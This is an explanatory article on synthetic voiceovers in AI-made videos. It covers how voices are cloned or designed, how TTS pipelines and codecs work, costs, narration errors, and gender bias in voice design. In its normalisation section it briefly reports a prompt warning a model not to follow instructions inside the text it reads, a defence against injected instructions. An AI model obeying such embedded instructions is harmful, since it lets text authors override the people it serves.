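# Synthetic voiceover in AI-produced video: how it is made, how it affects trust, and when it must be disclosed

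## What is a synthetic voiceover, and how is an AI-produced video made?

A synthetic voiceover is video narration in computer-generated speech. A text-to-speech (TTS) program takes a written script and returns a sound file. Such narration is used in lessons, product explainers, dubbed interviews and many history and news videos on YouTube. Often software also writes the script and supplies the pictures. An AI-produced video is one whose script, narration, pictures and editing come wholly or mostly from software. A video can have a synthetic voiceover without being AI-produced, as when a teacher writes her own lesson and has a program read it aloud.

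### Where the voice comes from

A video maker can get a synthetic voice in three ways. A stock voice is a ready-made voice that a provider offers to all its customers. A voice clone imitates a particular person and is made from recordings of that person. A designed voice is made from a written description or a list of attributes and is not meant to copy anyone. The speech software company ElevenLabs offers all three, and its documentation page *Voices* sets out what each requires. The company's library holds more than 10,000 ready-made voices. An "instant" clone needs less than two minutes of recorded speech. A "professional" clone needs much more, and the customer must pass a check that the recordings are of their own voice. To design a voice, the customer describes its age, gender, accent and tone in 20 to 1,000 characters, then chooses among three previews.

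In practice the categories overlap. Some of the voices in the ElevenLabs library are clones that their owners have put up for hire. A customer who picks one from the menu is using a stock voice that is also a clone of a real person, made with that person's consent. The company has paid more than $14 million to people who share their voices this way.

A deepfake is a synthetic recording that makes a real person seem to say or do something they never said or did, and nothing described so far meets that definition. *Someone AI-Generated a Completely Fake Eminem Song and It's Going Viral* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a clear musical example of a deepfake, almost twelve minutes of AI mimicry on YouTube under the rapper's name. A designed voice does not attribute speech to a real person. ElevenLabs states that its generated voices do not replicate or belong to any specific individual. A video with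 such a voice can still mislead people about its subject, or let them assume that a human expert is talking, but it does not use anyone's identity to do so.

Impersonation is harder to judge when a synthetic voice merely resembles a real person's. Roytburg (2025), in *This 22-year-old college dropout with an AI powered YouTube empire*, profiled Adavia Davis, whose most lucrative channel offers six-hour history documentaries to fall asleep to, with a narrator who sounds like a languid David Attenborough. A voice can sound like a famous broadcaster's without being cloned from it, and whether that is impersonation depends on how close the likeness is and whom viewers believe they are hearing.

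### From topic to upload

A ten-minute explainer on how medieval peasants got through the winter needs a script of about 1,500 words. That assumes a pace of about 150 words a minute, which *Voice Over Rates 2026* (2026), the price list of the voice-acting agency Voice Crafters, describes as natural for human voice actors. The maker may have to type only one line. On its page *Create videos with text prompts*, invideo promises that its widely used video generator can turn any topic into a script, visuals, subtitles, voiceover and music. The work still goes through separate steps, and a person could stop and look at the result of each.

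Creators often choose a topic because there is demand for it. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reproduces a real request to an AI agent from a beginner who wanted a YouTube subject that people search for without finding what they want. The user planned to use only free AI tools, never appear on camera, and earn money within two months. They didn't mention any subject they already knew about. Someone who chooses peasants in winter only because of demand would have to look things up to catch a wrong statement in the script.

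A language model then writes the script. *PaperTok* (Cristobal, Shin and colleagues, 2026) documents this step in detail for a system built to help researchers turn academic papers into videos of about 45 seconds. The model first extracts four findings from the paper and drafts opening lines, or "hooks", of at most fifteen words. It turns flat assertions into questions, partly to avoid overstating the research. It rates the hooks for engagement, relevance and emotional appeal, writes an eight-scene script for each of the best four, and then reviews the scripts for coherence, conversational tone, abrupt endings and leftover jargon. This review covers only style, and the researcher who uploaded the paper is responsible for accuracy. In a test with 18 researchers, this worked tolerably well. Sixteen used a generated script without changing a word, and the most common reason given for choosing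 one script over the others was its accuracy. One researcher chose a duller hook because the other scripts contained things that were not quite true.

These people had written the papers in question. The maker of the peasant video has no such advantage and can most readily check the script by comparing each claim with a good source, which is also the slowest part of the job. Pete Kelly, who runs the channel History Time, told 404 Media in *AI Generated 'Boring History' Videos Are Flooding YouTube* that he goes to academic journals and books, and that others can now produce in a day what used to take six months. A maker can ask the software to check, but such requests may be narrow. *VideoAgent* (2026) describes an agent that summarises news footage and narrates the summary, and one of its sample prompts includes an instruction to get key terms right, such as the name of a GPT model.

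The script then goes to the TTS program, usually with an instruction about style. PaperTok's default is "an influencer vibe with fast speech", to which a language model adds a suggestion suited to the script, such as an urgent tone for a paper on manipulative design. Users can preview the voice and rewrite the instruction, but 15 of the 18 researchers left it unchanged. A person can check whether the program has misread a date or mispronounced a name by listening to the whole recording, but apparently not everyone does. 404 Media's reporter heard the narrator of a two-hour history video break off into a long "FEEEE" an hour and a quarter in, then carry on. The video had 2.3 million views. Davis told Roytburg that his network needs about two hours of oversight a day, which is a third of the running time of one of his longest videos, although small paid teams also look after the channels.

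Pictures come from a generator or from a stock library. PaperTok measures the length of each stretch of narration and requests a generated clip to fit it. invideo says in *Generate AI videos with just text* that its software searches 16 million stock items for footage to match each scene. *Clips2Story* (2026) describes a system that selects and orders existing clips, using a prompt that calls for a strong hook, growing curiosity and a satisfying payoff. A correct sentence about the open hearth in a peasant's house may well be paired with a picture of a brick chimney. Most of the PaperTok researchers found one or two clips with invented or irrelevant details, such as glittery butterflies in a scene about classrooms. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Knowledge-Intensive Video Generation*, found the same fault in instructional videos, where it matters more. One outline correctly included the step of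 opening a car's passenger door to reach the air filter, but the generated video showed the driver's side.

Captions add no further check on accuracy. PaperTok takes its captions from the script, so they match the voiceover even when both are wrong. The thumbnail, the still image that advertises the video in a list of results, may also be AI-generated, and a careful maker would check that it shows something in the video. At upload, the maker writes a title and decides whether to name sources. PaperTok names them on a closing screen that shows the paper's first page, its authors and the person who made the video. All 18 researchers liked this screen, though some were uncomfortable with the words "created by". One felt "more like an approver", and another deleted their own name.

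### What the narration costs

Narration alone costs far less with software than with a hired reader. The prices for synthetic narration below come from ElevenLabs' *Flexible pricing for your needs* and Google Cloud's *Text-to-Speech pricing* as of late 2026. They are for 10,000 characters of text, which ElevenLabs estimates is ten minutes of speech.

| Narrator | Basis of price | Ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
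| ElevenLabs, Eleven v4 | $0.08 per 1,000 characters | about $0.80 |
| ElevenLabs, v4 Turbo | $0.04 per 1,000 characters | about $0.40 |
| Google Cloud, Chirp 3: HD | $30 per million characters, after a free million each month | about $0.30 |
| Google Cloud, Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS | $9 per million audio tokens, at 25 tokens a second | about $0.14 |
| Hired narrator, corporate or explainer video | flat rate for 751–1,500 words | $600–$700 |

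Google's price for the Gemini model doubles in January 2027, which brings ten minutes to 27 cents. The human rate comes from Voice Crafters, which has an interest in selling human voices but follows the non-union guide of the Global Voice Acting Academy. NAVA's *Rates* page, from an association of voice actors, points to the same guide. The guide covers the United States and Canada, and its rates are negotiable. Narration for a YouTube channel costs more, at $750 to $1,000 for an episode of three to five minutes. On these figures, a person costs between 750 and 5,000 times as much as a program.

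Synthetic and human narration differ just as sharply in speed. ElevenLabs quotes a latency of about 100 milliseconds for v4 Turbo, while a person needs at least ten minutes to read ten minutes of text, before any retakes or editing. Whole formats depend on these differences, including Davis's six-hour videos, which cost as little as $60 each to make. Hiring a narrator for six hours of audio would cost between $12,000 and $14,400 at the agency's rate for long recordings.

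Synthetic narration also makes errors cheap to correct. If a client changes the script after delivery, Voice Crafters charges at least $150 for even a short re-recording, while a synthetic voice can read a corrected sentence for less than a cent. Producers therefore can't cite the price of the voice as a reason to leave a known error in place. Finding errors still costs money, however. A hired narrator isn't paid to check facts, but is at least one person who has to read every word before the public hears it.

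### Who uses it

Synthetic speech has long been used for accessibility. Blind people rely on TTS in screen readers, and the same software can read aloud a description of what a video shows. People who have lost their speech can narrate in a synthetic voice, which can be a clone of their own voice made from old recordings.

Many viewers probably hear synthetic voices in translated videos without having looked for them. Corbett explained in *Here's Why You Might Be Hearing AI Voice-Overs On YouTube* (2026) that YouTube's auto-dubbing feature adds AI voiceovers in other languages. Viewers can avoid some of them by setting their preferred languages. The original speaker in a dubbed video may be a person who knows the subject well. ElevenLabs charges between $0.33 and $2.20 a minute for dubbing.

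The same holds for much teaching. *Script-to-Slide Grounding* (2026) describes a prototype that turns a slide presentation into an instructional video, using the teacher's speaker notes as the script and matching each sentence to the text on the slide. In PaperTok, which is used for research communication, the model writes the script as well. Eighteen researchers made their own videos with it, taking about 20 minutes per video. Cristobal and colleagues also surveyed these researchers, before they made their videos, and 100 members of the public. Respondents compared ready-made PaperTok videos with the output of two commercial converters, SciSpace, which narrates over figures from the paper, and PDFtoBrainrot, which sets slang over video-game footage. On a five-point scale, PaperTok scored 3.91 for engagement, against 2.94 and 2.92. It was level with SciSpace and ahead of PDFtoBrainrot for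 informativeness, accuracy and trustworthiness. The papers all came from human–computer interaction, and the ratings record how accurate the videos seemed, not how many of their statements were true.

Advertisers use synthetic voices too. Voice Crafters accepts them for drafts and placeholder audio but recommends human voices for anything customers will hear. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) notes that synthetic images and audio are also used to sell questionable health supplements.

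Some channels publish in bulk, for advertising money or for influence. In *The Infinite Slop Machine*, Neylan, Nazari and colleagues traced at least 29 coordinated YouTube accounts that published more than 7,300 videos on geopolitics between March and December 2025. The accounts used invideo's software to combine AI narration with stock footage and templates, and each posted about twice a day.

### Delivery and reliability

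All these videos are made with much the same software, but a researcher's summary of her own paper and the hundredth video from a content network differ greatly in how far viewers should believe them. Most of what makes a video pleasant to follow comes from the voice, the editing and the style of the script. Whether its claims are true depends on the research behind the script and on whether the pictures show what they are presented as showing. The script is already finished when the TTS program receives it, so if the peasant script contains six false statements, any voice will read out all six, however expressive it is. The program can add a small error by misreading a number, but it cannot remove one. A better voice therefore improves only the delivery, while a better language model may improve both the script's prose and its facts.

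Wang and Chen measured a similar separation between visual quality and factual accuracy in AI-generated video. They asked nine video generators to answer practical questions, such as how to set up mobile service on a Google Pixel 10. One convincing video showed a physical SIM card going into the phone, although the correct procedure takes place in software. The share of correct claims ranged from 46.5% for the worst generator to 86.8% for the best. People then judged which video in each pair was more factually accurate. The standard overall score for visual quality favoured the same video 48% of the time, about what chance would produce, while Wang and Chen's own count of correct claims agreed with the judges 71% of the time. The comparison used 108 pairs with one judge each. The claim counter also missed some visual errors, so the true accuracy figures may be lower, and the study tested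 images rather than voices. But the generators that made the most factual errors scored highest on several measures of visual quality, which is evidence against treating polish as a guide to truth.

A human voice is not a reliable sign of how a video was made either. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) describes a business that hires actors to front AI-written political videos. The videos are sensationalised and nearly identical, and they reach millions of viewers. Conversely, *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) covers YouTube's removal of 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views. Creators who make their own videos without showing their faces complained that the crackdown penalised them too.

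## How does a program turn a script into speech?

A script doesn't show how to say a date aloud, how to pronounce an odd surname or which word to stress, so a TTS program has to supply all of this. Suppose the script about medieval peasants includes this sentence: "Dr Buccleuch read the manor's accounts for 3 Jan. 1316." *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) describes the three-part chain that most mature commercial systems use to turn such a sentence into speech. A front end determines what to say, an acoustic model predicts how it should sound, and a waveform generator produces the audio.

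### One sentence, step by step

The front end begins with text normalisation, which writes out in words anything that isn't already an ordinary word. "Dr" must become "Doctor" and not "Drive". "3 Jan. 1316" becomes "the third of January, thirteen sixteen", and the full stop after "Jan" must not end the sentence. Handwritten rules do this well for regular items such as prices, but a rule suits only the material it was written for. *CoSE-E* (2026), a test of speech in business settings, uses a rule that spells out any run of four or more digits one at a time. This suits an order number, but it would turn the year 1316 into "one three one six".

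A language model can take over some or all of this work. *CoSE-E* uses one for abbreviations and symbols after the rules have dealt with the digits. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) reproduces a prompt that gives a language model the whole job, with a warning not to follow any instructions in the text. The main danger is a reading that is fluent but wrong. In *Last Words*, Li and Sproat (2026) give the example of a model that reads 1,234,567 correctly until the end, then says "seventy six" instead of "sixty seven". A listener who hasn't seen the script can't catch that. Li and Sproat tested two of Anthropic's Claude models on invented number systems, so that the models could not have seen the answers before. Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, did poorly on several of them. Opus 4.8, from May 2026, made no real errors, and its few mismatches came from bugs in the test.

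The program next works out how to pronounce each word. A traditional front end looks the word up in a dictionary and replaces it with phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. It also uses grammar to resolve ambiguous spellings. In "she read", the missing "s" shows that the verb is in the past tense and rhymes with "red". Some names are hard to guess from their spelling, such as "Buccleuch", which is pronounced "buh-CLOO". King reports that commercial developers still prefer phonemes, while many research systems learn pronunciation from examples. Those research systems have no obvious place to correct a mispronounced word, and they have few examples of rare names to learn from. *SonoEdit* (2026) attributes mispronounced names, brands and places to their scarcity in training data that is mostly English.

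The program must also choose the sentence's prosody, which is its melody, rhythm, stress and pauses. In King's example, "I like apples", a person might stress any of the three words. Older models learned to produce the average of their training recordings, and averaging three different stresses results in a flat reading that no person would give. Newer models choose one plausible reading at random. This makes them sound more human, but the same script gives a slightly different recording each time.

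The acoustic model then predicts the sound in a compact form, often a mel spectrogram, which is a grid showing how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. Finally, the waveform generator, or vocoder, converts this into audio, typically 24,000 numbers per second. In many current systems, a single model handles pronunciation, prosody and acoustic prediction together, and two designs for that model now dominate.

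### Predicting speech one token at a time

A language model works with discrete tokens, but sound is a continuous wave. A neural codec, a network that compresses audio and restores it, converts between the two. *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (Défossez, Copet and colleagues, 2022) introduced a widely used codec called EnCodec. Its encoder condenses the 24,000 numbers in each second of audio into 75 frames. EnCodec then replaces each frame with the nearest match from a codebook, a learned table of 1,024 entries. A second codebook approximates the remaining error, a third approximates what is left after that, and so on. The position of each chosen entry in its codebook is a token. The decoder adds up each frame's chosen entries and rebuilds the wave from the results.

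Since 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10, each token takes 10 bits to store. With eight codebooks, the arithmetic is:

- 75 frames × 8 codebooks × 10 bits = 6,000 bits per second
- 75 frames × 8 codebooks × 60 seconds = 36,000 tokens per minute

Uncompressed audio at 16 bits per number would need 384,000 bits per second, 64 times as much as the compressed version. Even with this compression, a ten-minute narration takes 360,000 tokens.

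Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, used these tokens to build VALL-E, a Microsoft system that treats speech as a language to continue. The model receives the phonemes of the script and the tokens of a three-second voice sample. It then estimates, for every possible next token:

P(next token | script, voice sample, all earlier tokens)

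The program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. VALL-E does this only for the first codebook, which carries most of the information, so it makes 4,500 predictions for each minute of speech. A second model fills in the other seven codebooks, each in a single pass. The system doesn't set the length of the recording in advance, so the model must also predict when to stop, which King says is a common source of error.

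Developers have since shortened the sequences. *FlexiCodec* (2025) compares EnCodec with newer codecs that use 12.5 frames a second or fewer. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (Xiang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses one token per frame at 12.5 frames a second, or 750 tokens a minute, drawn from a single codebook of 59,049 entries. Shorter sequences are faster to generate, but they hold less detail about the sound, so another component has to restore it.

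### Turning noise into speech

Flow matching starts from random noise and changes it, in small steps, into the features of speech. During training, the program mixes noise with features from a real recording:

mixture = (1 − t) × noise + t × target

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the real features). The model takes the mixture as input and learns to predict the direction from noise to target, which is target minus noise. *VoTSpeech* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the method in this form but applies it to a numerical description of a voice.

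If one cell of the spectrogram has a noise value of 0.2 and a target of 0.8, the direction is +0.6, and four equal steps of 0.15 reach the target. When the program generates new speech, there is no target to subtract from, so the model estimates the direction from the script and the desired voice, takes a small step, and estimates again from the new position. Thousands of cells change together, and the estimated direction can change at every step.

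Xiang and colleagues explain that converting sound to tokens can discard fine detail, and that the computation required rises with the number of tokens. However, a token model can start playing the beginning of a sentence before it has generated the end. A flow-matching model usually works on the whole passage at once and produces high-fidelity sound, but it must go over the passage many times.

Many systems therefore combine them. One is TTSonic, which Zhang, Zhou and colleagues presented in November 2026 for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A language model reads the script and predicts 25 tokens a second from a single codebook of 16,384 entries. That is 1,500 tokens a minute, compared with 36,000 in the EnCodec calculation. These tokens mostly record the words and prosody, not the speaker's identity. A flow-matching model adds the voice using a speaker embedding, a list of 192 numbers that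 can come from a recording or a written description. It produces a mel spectrogram with 50 frames a second, two for every token, and a vocoder converts that to audio. In the sentence about Dr Buccleuch, the language model would determine the stress and pauses, and the flow-matching model the voice.

### How the designs developed

The first versions of Siri joined together short pieces of recorded speech. In 2016, WaveNet showed that a neural network could instead generate the sound wave, one number at a time, without the poor sound quality of earlier computed waveforms. It was far too slow to use in products, and faster vocoders that start from a mel spectrogram, such as HiFi-GAN, have replaced it.

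In 2018, Tacotron 2 improved the step before the vocoder. It learned from paired scripts and recordings how to turn text into a mel spectrogram, without anyone labeling which letters matched which moments of sound. Companies deployed it widely. But models of this generation needed a professional's studio recordings to reach commercial quality, and they sometimes skipped words, repeated them or failed to stop.

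VALL-E reduced the dependence on studio recordings. It learned from 60,000 hours of speech, while earlier systems used a few hundred at most, and it could imitate an unfamiliar voice from three seconds of audio. Systems such as TTSonic have since replaced VALL-E's eight layers of tokens with one, and use flow matching to generate the acoustic detail.

King calls recent commercial systems a step backwards in text processing, because many rely on crude normalisation and leave the model to learn the rest. As a result, they make what King, quoting earlier work on normalisation, calls "silly errors" that older systems would never have made.

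### Why a false sentence sounds as assured as a true one

Neither program checks whether a sentence is true. VALL-E predicts speech tokens from the script, the voice sample and the earlier tokens, and TTSonic's language model predicts each token from the text and the tokens before it. If the scriptwriter mistypes 1316 as 1361, the program reads out the wrong year just as smoothly.

Training doesn't teach the models to check whether a script is true. They learn from recordings paired with transcripts, and they score equally well for reproducing a correct statement or a mistaken one. Xiang and colleagues then train their language model further with four basic rewards, none of which depends on whether the script is true: matching the script, keeping to a normal length, varying the delivery and pausing in plausible places.

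A hesitant synthetic voice is no better a guide to truth than a confident one. TTSonic's language model began as Qwen3.5, a text model that has presumably absorbed a good deal of history, and that knowledge might affect how it reads an absurd claim. But no part of the training Zhang and colleagues describe encourages the model to voice doubt. The wording of the script probably has a much larger effect. A sentence that starts with "perhaps" may well get a more tentative reading, whether or not the claim is true. Makers can also request such effects directly, since Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS accepts tags for breathing and sighing at chosen points.

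A human narrator can notice a mistake in the script. A historian reading her own script aloud may slow down or stop at "1361", and listeners may hear her doubt if she leaves it in the recording. The contrast with synthetic speech is much weaker for a narrator who reads any script for pay, because that narrator may know nothing about manorial accounts and the client wants an assured reading of exactly those words. A paid narrator who does spot the mistake will probably email the client and record a clean second take, and an editor will cut any stumble, so the finished narration sounds as certain as the synthetic one. This is an inference from how paid narration works, not a measured result.

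### Errors that the program adds

A TTS program can also misread the script, and many of the errors involve numbers and symbols. Xiang and colleagues tested six systems on 1,375 Chinese and English items such as dates, prices, abbreviations, codes and formulas, using another AI model to score the results. Their own system came first overall, with 65.7% correct in English and 68.7% in Chinese. In English it read 82.8% of the financial items correctly and 78.2% of the numbers, dates and times, but only 59.4% of the abbreviations and 45.1% of the formulas and units. The test consists entirely of awkward items, so these scores don't show how often ordinary sentences go wrong, but a history script full of dates and sums of money would contain many such items.

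Commercial products vary just as much. Luo (2026), in *CN-NewsTTS Bench*, tested seven on invented Chinese news sentences, with no help from rules or rewriting. Three speech recognisers transcribed the results, and an item counted as correct only if at least two transcripts contained an accepted reading. The share of correct items ranged from 24.4% for Amazon's Polly to 87.9% for ByteDance's Volcano. Every product read every percentage correctly. Sports scores were the hardest category, because many products read 96-91 as a range, "96 to 91". Google's Chirp 3: HD got none of the 224 scores right. These figures are for Mandarin and may not carry over to English. *Complex-Text Robustness Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis for Low-Resource Multilingual Text-to-Speech* (2026) likewise found that numbers and dates were the hardest category in languages with little training data.

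Programs also make smaller errors in names and codes. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, found swapped letters and missing or extra digits across all the models it covered. One model added a 3 to the end of a customer's request number. Error rates for names are especially uncertain because most studies measure them by having a speech recogniser transcribe the audio. Recognisers also make more errors on rare words, so a name like "Buccleuch" could easily count as a mistake even when the program reads it perfectly. *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (2026) ran recognisers on recordings of real people and found that they missed 1.5% of common words but 32.9% of very rare ones. Cross-checking with two more recognisers cut the apparent text-to-speech error to between a half and a third of its original level.

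The same caution applies to the word error rate, the usual overall measure, which counts replaced, missing and added words as a percentage of the script. On a standard English test, TTSonic scores 1.66% and recordings of real people score 2.14%. At rates this low, the recogniser's own mistakes may account for much of the total. On a separate set of hard English sentences, TTSonic scores 7.79%.

Dropped and invented passages are a more serious problem in long scripts. In *Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech*, Wang, Durmuş and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-TTS-0.6B, a small openly available model, read transcripts of customer support calls in one pass. They ran each script ten times, because the output varies at random, and then tested their own repair method.

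| Length of script | Average word error rate | Worst of ten runs | Worst of ten, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 words | 2.7% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| 500–1,000 words | 3.5% | 6.5% | 3.9% |
| 1,000–1,500 words | 4.2% | 11.2% | 3.3% |
| 1,500 words or more | 16.6% | 35.2% | 3.4% |

For a ten-minute script, the average in the last row would mean roughly 250 word errors. Most of the increase came from skips, in which the model left out ten or more words in a row, and from "hallucinations", runs of at least twenty wrong or added words. A larger version of the model did worse, at 29.9%. The repair method detects when the model is no longer following the script, goes back, and makes it continue in order. Video makers can avoid many of these errors by splitting a long script into short pieces, though the voice may then sound less consistent between pieces.

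Short clips can also contain errors. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) describes repeated, skipped and invented words as common in TTS systems built on language models. In *AlignDPO* (2026), human checkers found such faults in 24 of 53 clips from a base model, and in 10 and then 5 of 53 after two forms of further training. The checkers' main task was to validate an automatic detector, so the drop in faults is more informative than the starting rate. The long "FEEEE" that 404 Media's reporter heard in the history video may well be this kind of error, since King notes that these models sometimes add sounds that only resemble speech.

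Misplaced emphasis is harder to count because it doesn't show up in a transcript of the audio. "Dr Buccleuch read the *manor's* accounts" suggests that he left other accounts unread, a meaning that isn't in the script. King points out that most published evaluations give one overall score for naturalness and do not separate the kinds of mistake. There is therefore no good figure for how often stress falls on the wrong word.

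Makers can prevent or catch many of the other errors with little effort. They can write out dates and abbreviations in full before giving the script to the program. They can also have a speech recogniser transcribe the narration and compare the result with the script. Developers routinely do this, though King says they rarely report it. *Beyond the Benchmark* uses an even simpler test, which flags any clip that takes more than a second per word or runs more than 50% longer than a human recording of the same text. In an audit of 200 clips, the test missed 3 of the 57 faulty ones, but nearly half of the clips it flagged were fine. None of these checks would find the mistyped year, because they compare the narration only with the script or with the expected length.

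## How is a new voice made from a written description?

To clone a voice, software calculates the speaker embedding from a recording. A designed voice has no recording, so the software has to generate the embedding from a written description. For example, the maker of the video about medieval peasants might ask for "a calm older professor, low voice, unhurried".

### From description to narrator

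VoTSpeech, a system built by Yang and colleagues, creates a voice from a description in separate steps. First, a language model converts the description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Many other systems use a separate program, called a text encoder, for this step. The model hasn't received the script yet, so the script's content can't influence the choice of voice.

A smaller model then uses flow matching to turn random noise, in 16 steps, into numbers that represent one voice that fits the description. Some of these numbers form a speaker embedding, and the rest capture broader qualities of the sound. The language model takes these numbers and the script as input and determines the rhythm and stress, while another model generates the audio.

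The system learned how words relate to voices from 1,544 hours of Chinese recordings with AI-written descriptions. One model described each recording twice, and another compared the two versions and threw out cases where they badly contradicted each other. If the first model regularly labeled tired speakers as old, a request for an "older" voice would probably produce a tired one.

### Why one description gives many voices

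The request for a professor doesn't specify the accent, gender or exact pitch, so thousands of real people would fit it. Early systems learned to map each description to a speaker embedding. According to *Voice Attribute Editing with Text Prompt* (2024), the system PromptTTS 2 added random sampling because a description holds too little information to determine a voice. VoTSpeech also starts from new random noise each time, so repeating the request gives a different voice. ElevenLabs' *Design a voice* explains that a customer can get the same voice again by reusing the inputs and the "seed", the number that sets the random starting point.

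Many systems also have a setting for how strictly the voice follows the description, which works through classifier-free guidance. During training, developers delete the description from a share of the examples, so that the model also learns to generate speech without one. The share is 10% in *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026). When generating, the model makes one prediction with the description and one without, and the program combines them:

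guided prediction = u + w × (c − u)

Here u is the prediction without the description, c is the prediction with it, and w is the guidance weight. The program multiplies the difference between c and u by w and adds the result to u. If u is 0.2 and c is 0.5 for one number, a weight of 0 gives 0.2, so the description has no effect. A weight of 1 gives 0.5, and a weight of 2 gives 0.8. Any weight above 1 exaggerates whatever the description changes, so the professor's low voice may become even lower.

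Raising the weight usually reduces variety somewhat. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Controllability*, found that one system, VoxCPM2, produced a narrower range of voices as the weight rose above 1, though another showed no clear pattern. Sound quality can also suffer. ElevenLabs warns that high values of its "guidance scale", which seems to do the same job, can make a voice sound robotic. Tura-Vecino, Lacombe and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Classifier-Free Guidance Null Embeddings for Enhanced Controllable Speech Synthesis*, made their system work better at high weights by training it to represent the missing description instead of using a fixed blank, as others do.

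Lin and colleagues sent seven open systems the same general request thousands of times. Even at their most varied settings, all seven produced a narrower range of voices than real recordings of the same sentences. The study's main measure, roughly the number of clearly different voices in a set, ranged from 19 to 48 across the systems for elderly men. However, when the request specified an elderly speaker, four of the seven systems did worse than chance, so a request for an older professor may well produce a middle-aged voice. A classifier choosing among four age groups recognised those four systems' voices as elderly less than a quarter of the time.

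### Four ways to build a voice designer

A channel that creates a professor's voice for one video needs the same voice the next week, and systems differ in how they preserve it. *VoiceSculptor* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to design the voice and another to clone it. The first lists the pitch, speed, age and other attributes that the description implies, then generates a short sample recording. The second copies the voice in the sample and reads the full script. Su, Jia and colleagues (2026) argue in *CapTalk* that the copy also picks up the sample's mood, so a professor who sounds amused in the sample may sound amused throughout a passage about famine. Their system can instead store and reuse the speaker embedding, a numerical representation of the voice.

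*VoiceDesigner* (Hai, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) combines generation, cloning and editing in a single model. A maker who likes the professor's voice but finds it too cheerful can ask for a more serious delivery and keep the same speaker. *MOSS-VoiceGenerator* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) has the simplest design. Its language model reads the description and the script together and generates the speech directly. It doesn't create a separate voice to store, so a maker would probably have to clone the voice from the generated speech to use it again.

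MOSS-VoiceGenerator differs from other models in its training material. Huang and colleagues argue that studio recordings are too clean, and that models trained on them lack the breaths, irregular rhythms and spontaneous emotion of real speech. They therefore collected about 5,000 hours of audio from films and television, then added recordings from their own collections, many of them selected for expressiveness, which brought the total to about 25,000 hours.

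Three of the four teams tested their systems on the Chinese half of InstructTTSEval, a benchmark with three kinds of request: a list of acoustic features, a free description, and a role such as a nervous job applicant. Google's Gemini model judges whether each clip matches the request. The table gives the average share of matching clips and includes Qwen3-TTS, a competing system.

| System | Developers' own result | Retest by a rival team |
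|---|---|---|
| VoiceSculptor | 67.6% | 62.3% (Su and colleagues) |
| MOSS-VoiceGenerator | 77.3% | 67.4% (Yang and colleagues) |
| Qwen3-TTS | 81.5% | 72.8% (Yang and colleagues) |
| VoTSpeech | 76.7% | none |

Every retest gave a score 5 to 10 points lower. Qwen3-TTS ranks first on the developers' own figures, but Yang and colleagues' tests put their own system first, so a small lead on this benchmark is weak evidence that one system is better.

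The listening tests are also hard to compare:

- **VoiceSculptor:** 33 listeners gave it 3.67 out of 5 for following the description. Su and colleagues' listeners gave it 3.00 for overall consistency with the description.
- **VoTSpeech:** 24 listeners gave it 4.26 for following the description. A version without the separate voice-design step got 3.96, but the margins of error overlap.
- **MOSS-VoiceGenerator:** Crowd workers compared it with three competitors on 100 requests, without knowing which system had made which clip. They preferred it to all three overall, and also for naturalness and for following the description.
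- **VoiceDesigner:** 100 trained listeners rated English clips of human voices. It scored 3.93 for matching the description, close to ElevenLabs at 4.00 and well ahead of Qwen3-TTS at 3.10. For usability in a production, ElevenLabs led by 4.10 to 3.57.

Hai and colleagues also tested editing by asking for changes in emotion or speaking style. VoiceDesigner scored 4.13 for following the instructions, compared with 4.15 for real recordings of actors.

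None of these tests involved a long documentary narration. The benchmark takes its material from films, television dramas and variety shows, and seems to favour acted speech. When Su and colleagues added 300 hours of acting to 5,000 hours of conversation in their training data, their average rose from 67.5% to 73.7%. A system could score well as a furious police officer and still be a poor choice for a calm professor. The tests also give little evidence of whether a voice stays the same from one video to the next. Hu and colleagues admit that VoiceSculptor sometimes loses control of the requested attributes when it repeats a request, and that its elderly voices sound less natural and less consistent.

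### What a producer can choose

ElevenLabs' *Voice Design* recommends a template for describing a voice that covers language, gender, age range, persona and emotion. Its suggested characters include a politician, a therapist and a TV announcer, and one sample request is for "an authoritative voice with a neutral American accent". The template doesn't include social class, but a maker can suggest it through accent or occupation. A voice designed as a professor can therefore sound learned and well educated even if no scholar worked on the script.

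*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a team that gave an AI host for live events a male voice and was later asked for a female alternative. The case involves an interactive host rather than a video, but the paper also cites research in which a computer's voice alone triggered gender stereotypes about its expertise.

Customers can also keep a designed voice constant by saving one of the previews and using it for any number of scripts, though ElevenLabs recommends a professional clone for the most consistent quality. The technology would allow a company to use one saved professor voice on ten channels that appear to be independent, but this is not a documented case.

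Producers could also test voices against audience figures, though there seems to be no public account of a channel doing so. A producer could narrate the same script in two voices for less than two dollars, show each version to part of the audience, and keep the voice that people listened to for longer. This would select voices for how well they hold attention rather than for accuracy.

### What the model assumes about a professor

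If a request gives an occupation but no gender, the model has to supply one. Kuan and Lee (2025), in *Gender Bias in Instruction-Guided Speech Synthesis Models*, tested four versions of the open system Parler-TTS with requests such as "Act like a nurse", covering 109 occupations with 500 clips each. Compared with neutral requests, electricians, plumbers and carpenters were given male voices more often, while nurses, receptionists and teachers were given female voices more often. Adding "paying attention to diversity" to the request reduced the bias in some cases but increased or reversed it in others.

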